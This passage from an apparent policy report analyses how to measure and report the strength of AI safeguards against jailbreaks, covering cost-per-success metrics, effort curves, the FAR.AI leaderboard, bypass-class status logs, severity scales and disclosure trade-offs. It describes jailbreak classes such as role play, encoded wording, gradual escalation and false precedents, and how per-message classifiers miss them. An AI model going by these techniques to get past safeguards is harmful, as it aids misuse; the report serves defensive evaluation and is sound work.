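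Cheap random search can therefore show where a model is weak, but it greatly understates how weak the model is there. The results also come from one red-teamer, who had to spread the candidates evenly across the basic attack types and didn't tailor them to any model. Someone free to concentrate on Grok would probably have done better.

The expert pool also shows more fairly how a model changed. It contained ten universal biology jailbreaks that worked against Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none that worked against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. A single price for the whole model would hide the improvement in biology.

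### What the price leaves out

The dollar figures leave out the cost of the expert's skill. If designing the 500 candidates took a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $4,000, more than FAR.AI's entire bill for random search on Grok. FAR.AI also calculated the price as if the attacker already had its software. It acknowledges this and describes its figures as a relative comparison for anyone without that software.

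The test excludes adaptive attacks because FAR.AI considered them too expensive to run across so many candidates. FAR.AI notes that these attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test therefore omits the attacks most likely to succeed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts needed only hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for single exchanges, and even at several hundred dollars an hour, a day of such work costs far less than $14,000. But AISI's testers may have had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks.

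Account bans, which the formula omits, would instead raise the cost. An attacker who tried hundreds of failed candidates would send a developer thousands of suspicious requests. Birch's testers lost 45 accounts while finding one jailbreak. For a hosted model with good monitoring, replacing banned accounts could easily cost more than the requests.

The price also doesn't reflect how useful the answers are to the attacker. FAR.AI's reviewers checked that answers were specific and relevant, but they weren't subject experts and didn't check whether the answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, though a newer study that FAR.AI cites found that this effect disappears in more capable models. A $58 attack is alarming if it provides real help with a nerve agent, but much less so if the attacker could find the same information in a library book.

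### Cost per success

Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine success with effort. The simplest is to divide the average effort spent on each request by the attack success rate. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in conversation turns, attempts or rounds of revision, depending on the attack. It then divides the effort per success by the same figure for the unprotected model, which shows how many times more effort each success takes with the safeguard.

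Researchers built a safeguard for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it against seven attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation or repeated attempts. The safeguard multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122. The highest figure comes from an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7 percent), so one more success would have cut the multiplier to about 81.

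An average also doesn't show which requests an attacker can never get answered. An attacker who makes ten tries per request and gets answers to half of them averages 20 tries per success, and so does an attacker who makes one try per request and gets answers to 5 percent. The difference matters a great deal if the project needs most of the answers.

### Success rates discounted for effort

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the familiar success rate but take something off for successes that needed many calls to the target model. They argue that each extra call gives the developer's monitoring another chance to notice. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores:

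> 1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

K is the number of extra calls after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses all N extra calls scores 0.8. The test score is the average over all requests.

One attack in their tests succeeded on 17, 31 and 60 percent of requests to three small models. The discounted scores were 13.6, 24.8 and 48 percent, exactly four-fifths of the originals, because the attack always ran to its limit of 20 rounds. Every success therefore lost the full 20 percent, and the discount added no information. The limit also distorts comparisons between attacks, since a success after 250 steps out of 250 loses the same 20 percent as one after 20 out of 20.

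The 0.2 is chosen rather than measured. A developer that knows how likely its monitoring is to catch an attacker on each call could choose a better number, but it could then report that likelihood directly. Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the ordinary success rate alongside the discounted one. The average number of calls would be easier to understand than either the discount or the gap between the two rates.

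### Curves of risk against effort

A curve can show success and effort together without combining them into one number. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of requests that an attack has broken against the average computing used per request. It measures computing in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and includes the work of the target, the attacker's own model and the grader. It summarises each curve by the computing needed to break half the requests and by the curve's average height, which is greater when successes come early.

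Their curves show that a safeguard can look better or worse depending on the attacker's budget. They compared an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with one trained further for safety. When another AI model kept rewriting the prompts, the ordinary version resisted better at low budgets and the safety-trained one at higher budgets. A success rate measured at a single budget would have shown only one of these results.

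Curves can also show where an attack's success rate levels off, which an average cost per success doesn't show. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a tiny open model and then used them on a larger one. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15 percent, so spending more on the same method would have gained the attacker almost nothing.

Even a large proportional increase in the computing an attack needs may be too small to matter. Going from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models raised the computing needed for one attack 20-fold, but raised it less than threefold for a simple set of prompt templates, so an attacker could just use the templates. Even the more demanding attack took only about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor. A report that gives a multiplier should therefore also give the amount in minutes or dollars.

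Outsiders also can't draw these curves for most commercial models, because they don't know how much computing each answer takes. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts calls to the target model, which anyone can observe, and records calls to the attacker's own model separately. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches for better wordings had a success rate of 60.5 percent after five calls, compared with 43.5 percent for an attack that makes random changes. After 100 calls, the random attack had the higher success rate, at 96.0 percent compared with 91.5 percent.

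It was important to count calls to the target separately from the attacker's own computing, because the attack that needed the fewest calls did much of its work beforehand, rewriting prompts many times on the attacker's own computers. Such an attacker pays more for computing but leaves less for monitoring to detect.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) draws similar curves for agents, with limits on the number of strategies and the number of turns. It applies survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for waiting times, to the time until the first jailbreak. These methods can use runs that ended without a jailbreak, which an average over successful runs leaves out.

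For a hosted model, the best main measure is probably a curve of attack success against the number of calls to the target model, because calls are observable and each one risks detection. The report can then list the money spent, the attacker's own computing and the hours of skilled work separately, so that readers worried about a rich but unskilled attacker can weigh them differently from readers worried about an expert with little money.

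### A minimum standard and the risk of patching to it

FAR.AI published its leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily found jailbreak built from the listed techniques may reliably get harmful help from a model in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on what is already possible, since several developers run the necessary defenses in their products.

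A model that fails this standard is open to attacks that its competitors already block. Meeting the standard is much less informative, because an adaptive attack may still succeed. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models and domains need closer testing.

Such uses would give developers a strong reason to block the listed techniques and do little else. To guard against this, FAR.AI adapts published jailbreaks instead of copying them, combines them in more than 100 million ways, holds some attacks back and plans to revise the list. But every combination is built around one of 23 basic attack types, so a developer could train a classifier to recognise those 23 and pass the test without making its system much safer against other attacks.

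Research on small models shows that a safeguard may work against some attacks but not others. One that Miah and colleagues used for comparison cut one attack's success rate from 87 to 7.5 percent but another's only from 91 to 86 percent. The safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues studied made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable to an attack that adds strings of odd characters, raising the attack's success rate from 36 to 67 percent. The training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like those strings.

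Training on known attacks can also help against unfamiliar ones. Miah and colleagues trained their own safeguard on five attacks and tested it on those and two others. The average attack success rate fell from 79 to 13 percent for the original five and from 65 to 20 percent for the two new ones. Most of the protection carried over to the new attacks, although they were of the same general kind as the old.

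Blocking the listed jailbreaks is worthwhile even if a developer does nothing more. According to FAR.AI, anyone can find the ingredients of some of them in about fifteen minutes of searching, and blocking them would at least force attackers to work harder. But if a model now resists every jailbreak on the list, that is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it was in July 2026. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the problems, and developers may have trained later versions of their models on exactly these techniques.

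The leaderboard also includes no harmless requests. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 harmful requests in each of ten direct tries, before the model wrote anything. The classifiers may be excellent or very cautious, and readers can't tell which without a false-refusal rate.

Testers can check for narrow patching by keeping a second set of techniques secret and reporting results for both sets, along with the date the developer first saw the public set. If the next version of Grok went from 63 universal jailbreaks to none on the public techniques but failed as often as before on the secret ones, its developer would have blocked the public techniques without making the model more resistant to others.

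## Listing known ways past a safeguard and rating how serious they are

A list of known bypass classes (families of jailbreaks that share a mechanism), with the status of each, can show readers which weaknesses a developer has fixed and which remain. Jailbreak counts, success rates, hours and prices don't show this. If Grok's count of universal jailbreaks fell from 63 to none, readers would know that its developer had fixed something, but not what. Similarly, an attack success rate of 12 percent could come from a single weakness or from a dozen unrelated ones.

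The main open question about GPT-5.5 is whether OpenAI had blocked AISI's universal jailbreak by the time of release. A list of known ways past the safeguards, with one entry per class, would have answered it, because OpenAI would have had to mark the jailbreak as fixed, open or unknown.

No list can be complete. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 candidates, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. An empty list therefore means only that the developer knows of no way past its safeguards.

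### Classes instead of single jailbreaks

The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's random and expert searches together produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI built all of them from 67 building blocks, classified into four groups, and its expert used a few of these blocks repeatedly. Listing all 448 jailbreaks for Grok would be nearly useless, because many are variants of one another. A developer could probably describe most of Grok's weaknesses on one page by naming the blocks that recur in the successful combinations.

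Entries at this level can be short and still informative. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes five classes for newspaper readers:

- **Role play.** The attacker asks the model to answer as a character or expert whom the usual rules don't bind.
- **Hidden wording.** Codes, odd spellings or translations disguise a request that the model still understands.
- **Gradual escalation.** A series of harmless questions leads towards a harmful one. Microsoft, which named one such technique Crescendo, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.
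- **False precedents.** The attacker fills the conversation with invented examples of an assistant complying.
- **Disruptive strings.** Specially built strings of characters confuse the model's safety training.

Nobody could break a well-defended model with these descriptions alone, but another developer could learn from them where to look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. For example, if gradual escalation works on a competitor's model, the developer has reason to check whether its own classifier judges each message separately.

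Class names need to stay the same across reports, or readers can't tell whether a weakness has gone away or just has a new label. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, also sorts jailbreaks by mechanism. It plans to revise its taxonomy as new attacks appear while keeping the structure stable enough for comparisons over time.

### How much detail an entry gives

A developer can describe the same jailbreak at several levels of detail.

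| Level | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "One class of bypass is open in biology" | Discount the developer's general claims |
| Class | "Gradual escalation" | Test other models for the same weakness |
| Mechanism | "The classifier judges messages one at a time and misses harm spread over several" | Judge whether a fix deals with the cause |
| Recipe | The steps, settings and combination of techniques | Rebuild the jailbreak, given some skill |
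| Working prompt | The exact text or code | Use the jailbreak at once |

An entry for a bypass class stops at the third level. CNAS gives a good example of a mechanism in its account of an attack method that AISI developed in February 2026. Attackers had found closed models hard to jailbreak because they couldn't see how close a failed attempt had come to working. CNAS explains that the new method builds that feedback from the system's visible responses alone. A developer who reads this will realise that even a bare refusal gives attackers information, and that long runs of blocked messages from one account deserve attention.

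The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, stopped at the second level in a November 2026 report. Its investigators got four popular chatbots to produce viable plans for bombings or attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* notes that the GAO named the classes it used, including role play, encoded text and gradual escalation, but withheld its prompts. It also labeled the chatbots A to D and didn't reveal which company's model produced which plan. Readers therefore know that these classes worked in the spring of 2026, but can't check whether a given developer has dealt with them since.

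### What to record about each class

An entry needs at least eight fields. The table shows three invented entries for Birch, the stronger of the two hypothetical models. The first entry is the universal jailbreak that three specialists took 310 hours to find.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Gradual escalation | Role play | Hidden wording |
| Domain | Biology | Biology | Cyber |
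| Date found | 20 March | 6 February | 11 May |
| Found by | Three paid outside specialists | A tester in the ten-hour trial | A customer |
| Severity | Serious: detailed answers to 8 of 10 requests | Limited: a partial answer to one request | None: free tools do the same |
| Status | Technique blocked, class open | No working variant known | Open, no fix planned |
| Date fixed | 24 March (original technique only) | 19 February | None |
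| Fix retested | 2 April: original failed, 2 of 12 variants worked | 3 March: original and 12 variants failed | No fix to test |

The status field needs the most careful wording. A developer can quickly block one technique by training a classifier on it, and may then be tempted to write "fixed". In the first entry, the specialists' technique is blocked, but two variants of it still work. The retest should therefore include variants, preferably written by someone who knows how the technique works and did not build the fix.

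Even for the second entry, "no working variant known" is more accurate than "fixed". By the method used earlier for tests with no successes, 12 failed variants are consistent with up to 22 percent of similar variants working.

The retest field should also state who did the testing. Resilient Cyber notes that CAISI, the US testing centre, independently verified that Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported for Fable 5. This is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't cover other techniques in the same class.

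### Anthropic's severity scale

The severity field is the hardest to fill in consistently, because one person may rate a bypass "serious" and another may rate the same bypass "limited". In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It modeled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws from 0 to 10. The five CJS bands are None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

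To find the band, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further than existing tools | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many different tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
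| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

In these scores, Anthropic considers skill in cyberattacks under capability gain and skill in handling language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak could produce output that impresses a professional hacker but still take a prompting expert all day to operate.

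How much an attacker gains also depends on the quality of the output. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities, of which three are real. An attacker who can't tell which three gets much less from the list than an expert would, so Anthropic lowers the score when the attacker has to judge which results are real.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however widely it works and however many people know about it. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional band. The final band can be higher than the provisional one but never lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous individual output, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a combination with other open jailbreaks that makes them all worse.

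*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples from the two ends of its scale for rating jailbreaks. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces the kind of website database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The discoverability axis needs fixing before anyone uses it. Under the draft, a technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. An easy-to-find technique that one researcher has reported confidentially fits both descriptions. The higher score seems right, because other people could still find the technique.

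### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and got the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, as Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* reported. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021 and, separately, finding it today. For the earlier date, it assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw.

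Suppose instead that the jailbreak can find only Log4Shell, takes some skill to use, and is known to one trusted researcher. The individual scores here are invented, except for the zeros, which follow from Anthropic's rules.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Not scored |
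| Result | Total of 6, which sets a provisional band | CJS-0 |

In 2021, Log4Shell was a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. That is one of Anthropic's grounds for going above the provisional band, so the assessor would have had good reason to do so. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model output provides no gain and the scoring stops at the first axis.

The drop doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because that rule limits what an assessor can do with the total within a single assessment. A new assessment starts again with the tools available at the time.

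The flaw itself can still be dangerous when a jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* puts the EPSS estimate for Log4Shell in February 2024 at about 98 percent, higher than for nearly every other published flaw. Anyone with an unpatched server was still in serious danger more than two years after the flaw was disclosed. But attackers didn't need a jailbroken model to find it, and the CJS scale measures only what the jailbreak adds.

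### The Forum's framework and CNAS's four axes

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that it is strikingly similar to the draft from Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum. The framework scores each of four components from zero to three and adds the scores to give a rating from low to critical. In June, CNAS had proposed its own four axes to help the US government decide how to respond to a jailbreak.

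| | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely it works | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easy it is to get | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How long a task it survives | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
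| Domain | Cyber | Cyber | Any |
| Result | Sum, then five bands | Sum, then low to critical | No total |

Similarly named ratings can have different requirements. The Forum gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works without a redesign in two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The same jailbreak would get only a middle rating on CNAS's universality axis, because CNAS reserves the top rating for techniques that work across several domains, such as cyber and biology. A developer that reports "top marks for breadth" therefore has to say which scale it used.

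The top scores for capability gain also measure different things. Anthropic asks whether the output helps experts do serious damage. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum gives a three when the jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same model without safeguards. A weak model can meet that condition and still give attackers nothing they don't already have, which is the Forum's definition of a zero. The rule for zero presumably takes precedence, but the final version should state this.

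The Forum gives its lowest score for ease of discovery to jailbreaks that take a lot of money, special infrastructure or privileged access to find. Developers could base this score on the hours, prices and access conditions they have already measured. AISI's jailbreaks might score low on ease of discovery because its testers have grey-box access, but the score would have to rise if somebody found the same technique using an ordinary account.

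Unlike the other two, CNAS's depth axis separates jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long task by an agent. AISI took much longer to achieve the lasting kind with Fable 5. Anthropic's draft would reflect this distinction only indirectly, for example through a higher capability gain.

### Who decides the score

The rules in both drafts that use numbers come from companies whose models will be rated. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer that an outside body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Resilient Cyber's author acknowledges that he isn't neutral either, because he helped found OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System.

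Who sets the individual scores probably matters more than who owns the rules. A developer that scores capability gain at zero never has to score the other three axes, so there is no total and the rule against lowering one doesn't apply. The rating then depends almost entirely on one comparison with existing tools, which the developer will usually have run itself.

People who find flaws have the opposite incentive, since a critical rating brings them more attention. In November 2026 the security firm Calif published details of a flaw in the standard software for running Java programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports that Calif scored it 9.2, which counts as critical, while Oracle, which helps maintain the software, scored it 8.1, which counts as high. The gap may come from the scoring method rather than self-interest, because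 Calif used version 4.0 of CVSS and Oracle used version 3.1. Still, someone who saw only Calif's score would have thought the flaw more serious than someone who saw only Oracle's.

When the finder and the developer disagree about how serious a bypass is, a status log can print both scores, along with the version of the scale. For serious disputes, CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce the attack and its variants and try them on other companies' models. The tests on other companies' models would replace the developer's own comparison with an independent one.

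### When the baseline moves

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, because one that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm. But it also means a score can fall when nobody has fixed anything. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, an unfixed jailbreak in Birch could drop from High to None.

Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to other available tools can become circular. Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, are the only tools that can write a certain dangerous exploit, and each has an open jailbreak that unlocks it. Both developers could report a severity of None because attackers can already get the exploit from the other model. Yet attackers would lose the exploit if both developers fixed their models.

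This is a plausible reading of the rules. Under the Forum's framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the alternatives include black-market services and other language models with fewer safeguards. FAR.AI warns in a press release that attackers refused by one model can move to the next. If developers may use such models as the baseline, each new competitor that releases a poorly safeguarded model makes everyone else's unfixed jailbreaks look less serious.

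The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry.

A fixed baseline would be worse, because discoveries like Log4Shell would stay rated as critical forever. To keep the history visible, each entry should instead name the tools used for comparison and the date, and keep the old score when a new one replaces it. The developer should also state whether the score fell because of a fix or because other tools became as capable. To avoid the circular case, the developer could leave jailbroken models out of the baseline and count only what attackers can get without breaking anyone's safeguards.

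### What a total of six means

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A gain of 4 is worse than a gain of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding such scores can therefore give the same total to jailbreaks that aren't equally serious.

The imagined Log4Shell jailbreak of 2021 scored 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6. A second jailbreak might give modest help with several kinds of attack, take some skill to use, and be a little easier to find, for a score of 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. Both fall in the same provisional band, although the first exposes a flaw in software used worldwide and the second saves a mediocre hacker some time.

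Adding is easier to defend if each point stands for a multiple. Suppose every extra point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as serious. The four effects then multiply:

> seriousness = 3^gain × 3^breadth × 3^ease × 3^discoverability = 3^(sum of the four scores)

In that case the sum is the right number to calculate, and it fits Anthropic's intention that the bands should grow exponentially. The formula also needs a special rule for jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing. Their seriousness should be zero, but no power of three is zero, so the assessor has to stop before adding.

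The weakness is the assumption that a point is worth the same on every axis. If each point of capability gain multiplied seriousness by five and each point on any other axis only doubled it, the first jailbreak's seriousness would be 5⁴ × 2² = 2,500 and the second's would be 5 × 2⁵ = 160. The first would be about 16 times as serious, even though both total six points. Anthropic has published no measurements that would establish these multiples, and its assessors have to rely on their power to raise a jailbreak's band when the sum looks too low.

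Giving the factors different weights doesn't solve the problem by itself. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, multiplies each of four factors by a weight and adds the results to get a score out of ten. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers with an average fidelity of 80 percent. The weights are 0.25 for companies, 0.15 for models, and 0.3 each for subjects and fidelity, so the score is 6.95.

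If fidelity fell to 20 percent, the score would drop only to 5.15, because the other factors would make up for mostly poor answers. The formula also has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that reliably extracts widely available information from every company's models could score 10, while Anthropic would rate it CJS-0.

The simplest remedy is to print the individual scores next to the band. "Gain 4, breadth 0, ease 2, discoverability 0" fits on one line and gives a reader far more information than "6" or "Medium".

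### Severity and urgency

Years of experience with CVSS suggest that people will use any severity score to decide what to fix first, even if it doesn't suit that purpose. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked about as well as choosing at random. Attackers may not exploit a severe flaw, or may be unable to reach the machine it is on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances.

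Log4Shell shows how quickly those circumstances can change. One security company's daily count of probably successful exploitations, published by Dark Reading, rose from 46 on 11 December 2021 to 28,313 on 16 December, while the vulnerability's CVSS score was 10.0.

The three jailbreak schemes rate how easily an attacker could get a technique, but not whether anyone is already using it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A status log should therefore have a ninth field for known misuse, with the date on which the developer last searched its records.

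How urgent a jailbreak is also depends on what the deployed model can do. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision, where the same jailbreak could do much more damage. A developer can't score every customer's setup, but it can state which tools the model had when testers found the jailbreak. Customers who give the model more powerful tools will then know that the published severity is too low for them.

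### Why biology needs a different scale

The capability-gain axis of the CJS scale, the most detailed scale available, would work badly for biology. Anthropic gives high scores to output that helps cyber experts and lower ones to output that helps only novices. In biology, developers worry a great deal about novices, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1. A jailbreak that gave a novice competent instructions might teach an expert nothing, and would then get a low score even though the safeguards exist to prevent that harm.

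Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can run a scanner and a jailbroken model on the same code and see which finds more flaws. But checking whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen may take laboratory work that nobody should do, so assessors have to rely on experts' judgment of that advice.

Breadth also means something different for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. In cyber, a technique that works on many targets lets an attacker repeat the damage. Someone making a biological weapon may need only one that works, but has to complete every step of making it, so breadth should measure how much of a single project the jailbreak covers. Anthropic already uses a similar test in its ASL-3 summary, which considers whether a jailbreak answers most questions in a domain.

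CNAS's axes carry over to biology more easily because they don't refer to cyberattacks or require a total. For the first entry in Birch's log, a developer could write:

> The technique works on most harmful biology requests but has not been tested in other domains (universality). It works in conversations of several turns but has not been tested with agents (depth). It produced detailed answers to 8 of 10 requests, and two virologists judged that five of the eight would help a novice more than public sources do (unlocks). Three testers and our staff know the technique, and a newcomer who had it could use it in 25 minutes (diffusion).

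## Deciding what to publish, withhold or delay

Birch's status log would help a government official judge how worried to be. It could also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon, because it names a class of technique that got detailed answers and records that two variants still work. Every measure of safeguard strength is open to some version of the objection that a candid report helps the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

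### What attackers could learn

Publishing a ranking of models by safeguard strength saves attackers from having to try several to find the weakest. FAR.AI published one in July 2026, so anyone can now start with Grok 4.5. A list of bypass classes would also help attackers choose which method to refine. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans.

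A weakness that one developer publishes may also exist in models whose developers haven't heard of it. Timm and colleagues give three examples of techniques that consistently raised success rates across models and domains, although others helped only in some. They also regard a technique's mechanism as more valuable than its exact wording, because they expect developers to have blocked the well-known wordings. So describing a technique without a usable prompt is safer than publishing the prompt, but can still do harm.

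Some faults take a long time to fix. A developer can often block one prompt within days, but blocking a whole class of prompts may mean redesigning a classifier, and nobody can recall copies of a model whose weights are public. Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't remove answers that attackers already have, such as instructions for a nerve agent.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

Attackers can find much of this themselves. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from published papers, public code, social media, forums and chat servers. Its ranking saves an attacker only a little money. By FAR.AI's average figures, someone with its software would pay about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, or $24 for cyber alone. Trying every candidate on all four models would cost about four times as much, if attempts cost the same on each, so knowing to start with Grok saves roughly $70 to $175.

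Someone without the software would gain more from learning which techniques work, because that knowledge would replace some of the skill that made FAR.AI's expert much more successful than random search.

Law-abiding people can't test safeguards the way attackers can. A hospital choosing a model can't reasonably try to extract weapons instructions from each one, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that doing so would break the developers' usage policies. Secrecy therefore hides weaknesses from buyers and regulators more reliably than from attackers. If a jailbreak works on several models, publishing it is more dangerous, but telling only one company is also more dangerous because it leaves the other developers exposed.

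### Locks, ciphers and land mines

People argued about whether to publicize security weaknesses long before computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain. One of them, made by the Bramah company, had been in the firm's window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs took about 51 hours over 16 days to pick it. Some people complained that the publicity would teach burglars how to pick locks. Charles Tomlinson replied in his 1853 treatise on locks that burglars already knew more than honest people could teach them, and that the public was better off knowing the facts.

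In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but not a whole system. In AI safeguards, the nearest equivalents to a key are the exact thresholds of a classifier and the attacks that a developer holds back for testing. The developer can keep these secret and replace them easily. A safeguard that works only while nobody realises it reads messages one at a time would fail Kerckhoffs's test. But his rule is advice for designers, and it doesn't settle whether the owner of a flawed system should announce the flaw before repairing it.

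*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to work out when computer experts are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when soldiers are right that "loose lips sink ships." According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), the model rates a set of factors as high or low, including how much an attacker learns from each attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use land mines to explain Swire's contrast between armies and software makers. An army hides its mines because outsiders can teach it little about them. Software flaws are hard to hide, and programmers who learn of them can fix the code.

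By Swire's reasoning, hiding a weakness in a popular hosted model should delay attackers much less than hiding a mine does. Someone attacking the model can make thousands of tries, learn from each and share the results, while a soldier who misjudges a minefield may not get a second try. Account bans narrow the difference, because a banned attacker needs a new account to keep trying.

### What happened when people published software flaws

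The software industry has some data on whether disclosure helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied records from 14 honeypots, which are computers that researchers put online to attract attacks. Nobody uses a honeypot for ordinary work, so attacks are easy to tell from legitimate traffic.

Arora and colleagues picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch. They compared the change in attacks on one kind of flaw with the change in attacks on another over the same time.

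| Event | Change in attacks per computer per day | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| The vendor patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw, which also reveals it | +0.25 | 0.20 |

The last result could easily be chance, but attackers do seem to learn from patches. The first attack came 16 days after publication on average if a patch accompanied the announcement, and 40 days after if it didn't.

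The evidence that publication attracts attacks is stronger than the evidence that patches reduce them. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, publication was still associated with more attacks (0.11 a day), but patching a public flaw was also associated with more (0.17 a day). When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the time since each event, patching was again associated with fewer attacks. Their estimate of about 31 fewer a day is hard to believe, since public flaws without patches attracted fewer than one attack a day on average.

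The study's relevant sample is also small, because attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. The study counts attempts rather than damage, and honeypots probably attract too many simple attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

Attack counts also don't measure one benefit of publication, which is that it makes vendors act faster. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work, by two of them and others, in which vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early. They also cite a theoretical model in which neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and a deadline pushes the vendor to finish the patch.

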